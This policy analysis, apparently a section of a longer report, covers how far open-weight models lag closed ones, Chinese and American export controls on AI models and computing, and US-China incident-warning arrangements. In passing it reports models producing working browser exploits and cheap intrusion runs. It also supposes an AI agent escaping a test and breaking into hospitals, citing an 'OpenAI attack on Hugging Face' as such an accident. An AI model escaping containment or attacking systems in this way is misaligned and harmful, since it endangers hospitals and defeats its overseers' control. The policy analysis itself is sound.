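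Some American developers also trail the leading models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, more than seven months after the company's closed model o1 had passed that level. According to Raschka, Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier at its release, almost three times as far behind as K3.1 Pro. Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April 2026, just below Opus 4.6, which was two months older.

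The open-weight lag therefore depends partly on what companies choose to release. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model, the lag would disappear even though no Chinese developer had caught up. It would grow if Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing their weights, even if their technology kept improving.

### What a constant lag means for safety

Even if the lag never shrinks, open-weight models still gain each dangerous ability some months after it first appears in a closed model. UK AISI treats this period as preparation time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed a large jump in cyber ability in April 2026. If the lag is four to seven months, comparable open-weight models would arrive between August and November, and anyone could run them without the original safeguards.

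The preparation time mainly helps defenders who already have access to the closed model. The lag is also an average. A developer might match the leaders' skills in cyber much sooner than in biology, so defenders should not plan around a single date.

Attackers may also be able to do more with a slightly weaker model if it is cheap. One run against UK AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro did not get as far through the network, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

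A model can be dangerous without matching the frontier. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Mozilla's developers first publish such fixes in the browser's public code. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per exploit, even though Epoch AI had put it six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability.

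## Controls and agreements across borders

Governments that worry about a model made abroad, such as GLM-5.3 and its exploits, rarely have authority over its developer. They can act on what enters the country, such as an app and the data it collects, or restrict what leaves, such as chips and computing power. They can also ask the developer's government for help. The United States and China took a step toward such cooperation in September 2026, when they agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents.

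### Action against foreign apps and developers

Most early cases rested on laws that legislators had written for other purposes.

| Government | Target | Legal basis | Measure | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | DeepSeek | EU data protection law | Order to stop processing Italian users' data | Downloadable weights, and copies hosted by other companies |
| South Korea, February 2025 | DeepSeek | Privacy law | Suspension of new downloads until April 2025 | Installed apps, the website and the weights |
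| Taiwan, Australia, South Korea and others | DeepSeek | Government's control of its own equipment | Bans on official devices | Everything, for private users |
| United States, January 2025 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Export control law | Suppliers need a licence to sell it controlled goods | Its apps and weights |
| Britain, January 2026 | X, over Grok | Online Safety Act | Formal investigation | Grok, and the weights of early versions |
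| European Union, January 2026 | X, over Grok | Digital Services Act | Formal proceedings | Grok, and the weights of early versions |

Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. EU data protection law also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, so the authority disagreed and issued an order against the company. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

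South Korea's privacy regulator achieved more because DeepSeek cooperated. The company suspended new downloads, revised its privacy policy and put its app back in the app stores about two months later.

Neither case affected DeepSeek's weights. A company in Milan that runs R1 on its own server sends no data to Hangzhou, so it largely avoids the privacy problem, but its copy is still just as easy to jailbreak. A privacy order may move some users from DeepSeek's app, where the company can monitor use, to unmonitored copies.

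Governments can ban an app on official devices without proving that the company broke a law, but such bans protect only official data.

### American proposals on Chinese models

*Red Lines* recommends that the US Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of every advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release and set security testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. By June 2026, the department had published only three assessments, each weeks or months late. CAISI and UK AISI were faster with Kimi K3 in July, but still took a week.

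Neither proposal would ban Chinese models. The second could do more for safety, because a cloud host can block an attacker, while a public warning helps only if customers read it.

*Red Lines* also states that the United States had not sanctioned any Chinese AI developer since 2024, which seems to be wrong. According to the Hindustan Times opinion article *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy* (2025), the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military, which Zhipu disputed. The listing restricts what Zhipu can buy but not what it can sell or give away. The company, now called Z.ai, offers its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

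### Foreign action over Grok and OpenAI

American developers have faced foreign regulators too. After the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission each opened a case against X, the social network that offers Grok. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act, and the Commission up to 6% under the Digital Services Act. Within days of Ofcom opening its case, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

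Both laws concern how a platform deals with illegal content. They gave the regulators a quick way to act against X, which has millions of British and European users and a business to protect. The laws would be of little use against someone who makes the same images at home with a downloaded image generator, because there would be no platform to fine. The police could still prosecute that person.

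Australia opened an inquiry into OpenAI after one of the company's incidents in 2026. Such an incident is harder to investigate than Grok's images, which anyone could see, because only OpenAI can see most of what its agents do in internal tests. A foreign authority therefore depends on what the company hands over or on help from American investigators.

### What China's draft export catalogue would control

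On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

The draft would require a licence for a large model's core technology if the model reached any one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters or a "global leading" level. ChinaTalk explains that "global leading" means in the world's top ten.

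The size limit matters most for now, because Kimi K3, Baidu's Ernie 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 exceed it, while no released Chinese model is thought to have reached the compute threshold. Developers would find the top-ten condition harder to avoid than the size limit because it covers overall performance, special skills, amount of use, training efficiency and safety. Read literally, the condition could require an export licence for a model because it ranked among the ten safest in the world.

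Core technology includes the weights, source code, unpublished design details and methods that make training more efficient. An engineer who sent only the training code to a foreign partner could therefore be exporting controlled technology.

The draft would also ban the export of models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive category, and require a licence for those trained on "important data", such as information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions for important data. One applies if the data were lawfully public. The other applies if they made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer met further conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing them. If officials measured that share in tokens, a training set of 36 trillion tokens could include up to 36 billion tokens of important data.

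Some bans apply to offensive cyber tools. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists AI that writes malicious code, changes it to avoid detection and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence but not be banned, presumably because defenders also use it.

### One model, several routes abroad

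How a model leaves China would matter as much as its size. The table applies the draft to a hypothetical, unpublished model with 3 trillion parameters, assuming that its developer used no core or important data. The treatment shown is based on the commerce ministry's answers to journalists, which IT之家 reprinted.

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreign customers use the model through an app, website or API | No export licence |
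| Installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence |
| Gives the weights to a foreign company for that company's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights as open source | Automatic licence |
| Sends abroad weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The exemption for apps and APIs makes sense for safety because the developer can still ban a foreign attacker. Automatic approval for open source is much harder to defend on safety grounds, because a published model could reach every attacker whom an ordinary licence might have kept out. A bank could also have to go through a review to get a private copy of a model that an anonymous hacker could later download without one.

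Even an automatic licence would require the developer to notify the ministry, which might give officials a chance to object informally before publication. But the ministry describes the procedure as close to immediate approval, so officials would have little time to test a model.

### Which parts of the Chinese draft are in force

The public comment period closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (3 December 2026) still treated the catalogue as a consultation draft, so the proposed bans and licences were not yet binding at that date. Akin warned that their scope was unsettled.

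Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies. This temporary duty took effect on 16 October and also covers exports that companies had started but not finished by then. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it to someone abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases. Companies decide for themselves whether a technology is on the list, so the register will probably be incomplete.

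The rule on foreign control could apply to cases like that of Manus, a Chinese AI agent start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities reviewed the deal on security grounds and had it reversed. ChinaTalk expects that under the new system such a sale would need an export licence, even if the company had moved its headquarters.

It is less clear whether a developer must register before publishing weights. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk reads as a possible reference to open-source releases. If so, the ministry is collecting information about these releases but has not yet decided how to control them.

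### The American rule on overseas computing

The United States has long restricted sales of its best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company whose headquarters or parent is in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. Companies from Macau and about 20 other countries, including Russia and Iran, face the same limit.

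The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 chips do 3 × 10¹⁷. Training a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly the estimate for Kimi K3, would then take a little over two years, so the limit is enough for smaller projects but not for a competitive flagship model.

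The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company could not avoid it by renting 500 chips in each of two linked centres. It also covers chips already installed. A Malaysian data centre that had bought 2,000 H100s for local customers would need American permission before renting them to Moonshot. Operators who already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission to continue, according to VOA.

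Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by having a foreign firm train the model for it. Suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for US-based companies that report on how the chips are used.

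The rule may not survive a legal challenge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that issued it, had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export. It had also supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale takes this support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale sees as evidence of a split within the government.

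### Effects on Chinese release dates

Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. It released GLM-5.4 instead, based on an existing model with a quarter as many parameters. Anonymous sources told Reuters that OpenAI's and Anthropic's improved protections against distillation had caused part of the delay, and that the new rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

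The rule took effect only in November, and existing providers have until February to get permission, so it can hardly explain why Z.ai missed its November date. It could affect Moonshot more, because Moonshot rents its computing power, mostly abroad. The company has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with the company estimated that K4 might now come around the middle of 2027, about six months later than at its usual pace. That estimate assumes Moonshot loses all its overseas access, which BIS could prevent by granting licences.

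Nvidia reacted quickly, telling partners to stop delivering servers to four countries in South-East Asia, according to a Financial Times report relayed by GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026). Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia chips in Indonesia. It is looking for capacity in Europe, but a large European data centre with the same chips would need the same permission.

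Chinese developers' other option under the export controls is to use Chinese chips. Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on systems that use its processors, while Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

### Safety or advantage on the Chinese side

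China's commerce ministry says its draft is a safety measure that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and other malicious groups and keep AI under human control. The bans on malicious-code tools support this claim. They address a specific danger, and *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, uses them as its main example of why controls are necessary.

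The rest of the draft looks more like industrial policy. It lists AI models alongside chip designs and solar panel production, and its tests of size and popularity do not measure what a model could do to a power grid. Beijing has also used the catalogue in past disputes. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that the new proposal targets industries in which China has a growing edge.

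The draft would approve open-source releases automatically, seemingly because open weights have won Chinese developers users and trust around the world and the ministry is reluctant to give that up. A government concerned only with safety would examine open releases most closely, and one that wanted only to keep its technology at home would not approve them automatically. The draft would serve safety for a few cyber tools and national advantage for most of the rest of what it covers.

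### Safety or advantage on the American side

The US rule is officially meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing chip controls. It applies regardless of how safe a model is, so Moonshot would need the same licence even if Kimi K3 refused every request for an exploit. BIS reviews requests individually, so it could ask for better safeguards in return for a licence, but the published conditions concern ownership and computing power.

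President Trump's remarks also suggest that competitive advantage is a motive for the chip controls. He told Fox News that the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). Selling China only older chips would keep it behind the United States, whether or not that improved safety.

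The rule could still make people safer by accident. If the next Kimi model arrives six months late, hospitals and utilities get six more months to fix flaws before attackers can download it. This benefit is temporary, and the rule could also weaken the American position in later negotiations about safety. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by VOA, expects that a shift to domestic chips could make Chinese AI less vulnerable to outside restrictions over time. American officials would then have less to offer or threaten.

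Critics go further and call the controls a failure. The opinion article in the Hindustan Times argued in August 2025 that Z.ai had built a leading model despite its listing, so restrictions only encouraged China to make its own chips. One successful launch is weak evidence that the controls failed, because Z.ai might have done even better with more chips. The company's later delays also suggest that limits on computing power matter.

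The US government has been less consistent about controlling exports of models than exports of chips. The Biden administration issued a control on the weights of advanced models in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the control (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025)) and repealed it in the November 2026 rule. Yet in June 2026, before the repeal, it asked Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a restriction it later lifted (KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026)). China's draft would control weights at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same as in the repealed US rule.

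### The channel and dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. He also wanted to avoid misunderstandings between the two systems (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

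Such a channel could be valuable in an accident. Suppose an agent escapes from a test at a Chinese company and breaks into American hospitals. Officials in Washington might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese state and retaliate. A quick warning could prevent that mistake and help the hospitals stop the agent. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows that accidents like this can happen.

The channel is less suited to deliberate attacks, because Beijing would probably not send an alert about a hacking campaign like Vapor Panda's. Even for accidents, much remained undecided two months after the agreement. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

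The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on overseas computing took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). An earlier understanding between the two countries covered only decisions about nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean very little, because it would cover an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice without time to judge them.

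The Chinese account was more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi calling for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks, and for AI to stay under human control. Neither account mentions a shared test, a definition of a serious incident or a limit on what companies may release. The Shenzhen meeting therefore produced a broader principle but no visible progress on the practical questions left from September.

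Trade disputes may also get in the way. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" with the computing rule and threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Cooperation between testing institutes

Testing institutes have made more practical progress, mainly among American allies. UK AISI and CAISI could jointly assess Kimi K3 without an agreement with China because Moonshot had already made the model available to customers.

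The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States, the European Commission, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Its members have tested the same models together, including in different languages. Joint testing can reveal problems that one institute would miss, such as a model that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Korean. It also helps institutes tell whether their results differ because of the model or because of how they ran the test.

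China was not among the ten, so the network does little to settle disagreements such as the one between CAISI and the Beijing institute over how safe DeepSeek's models are. The two could settle much of it by running the same questions on the same copy of a model and publishing both sets of results. They would not have to share secrets, since the weights are public. Unreleased models would be harder to compare this way because governments restrict who may see them, and even Britain lost access to some American models for a time in 2026.

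### Promises that nobody can check

None of these arrangements lets one country verify what happens inside another country's AI companies. If China or the United States reported no serious incidents for a year, the other could not tell whether there had been none or whether officials had kept them quiet. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or answering customers' questions. A finished model would also be hard to track because it fits on a few hard drives.

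The agreements also provide no penalties. A joint test ends with a report, and a developer in either country can release the model whatever the report finds. If one government breaks a commitment about warnings or military decisions, the other can respond only with general pressure, such as tariffs or tighter chip controls, which would hurt companies that had no part in the breach.

The American and Chinese governments have begun to collect some of the information that verification would require. Data centres that follow the American rule will have records of which Chinese companies rent large amounts of computing power, and China's register lists technology that leaves the country. A treaty limiting training runs, or the kind of pause some American developers say they would join, would need both kinds of record. Each government collects these records for its own use and has not yet offered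 to share them.
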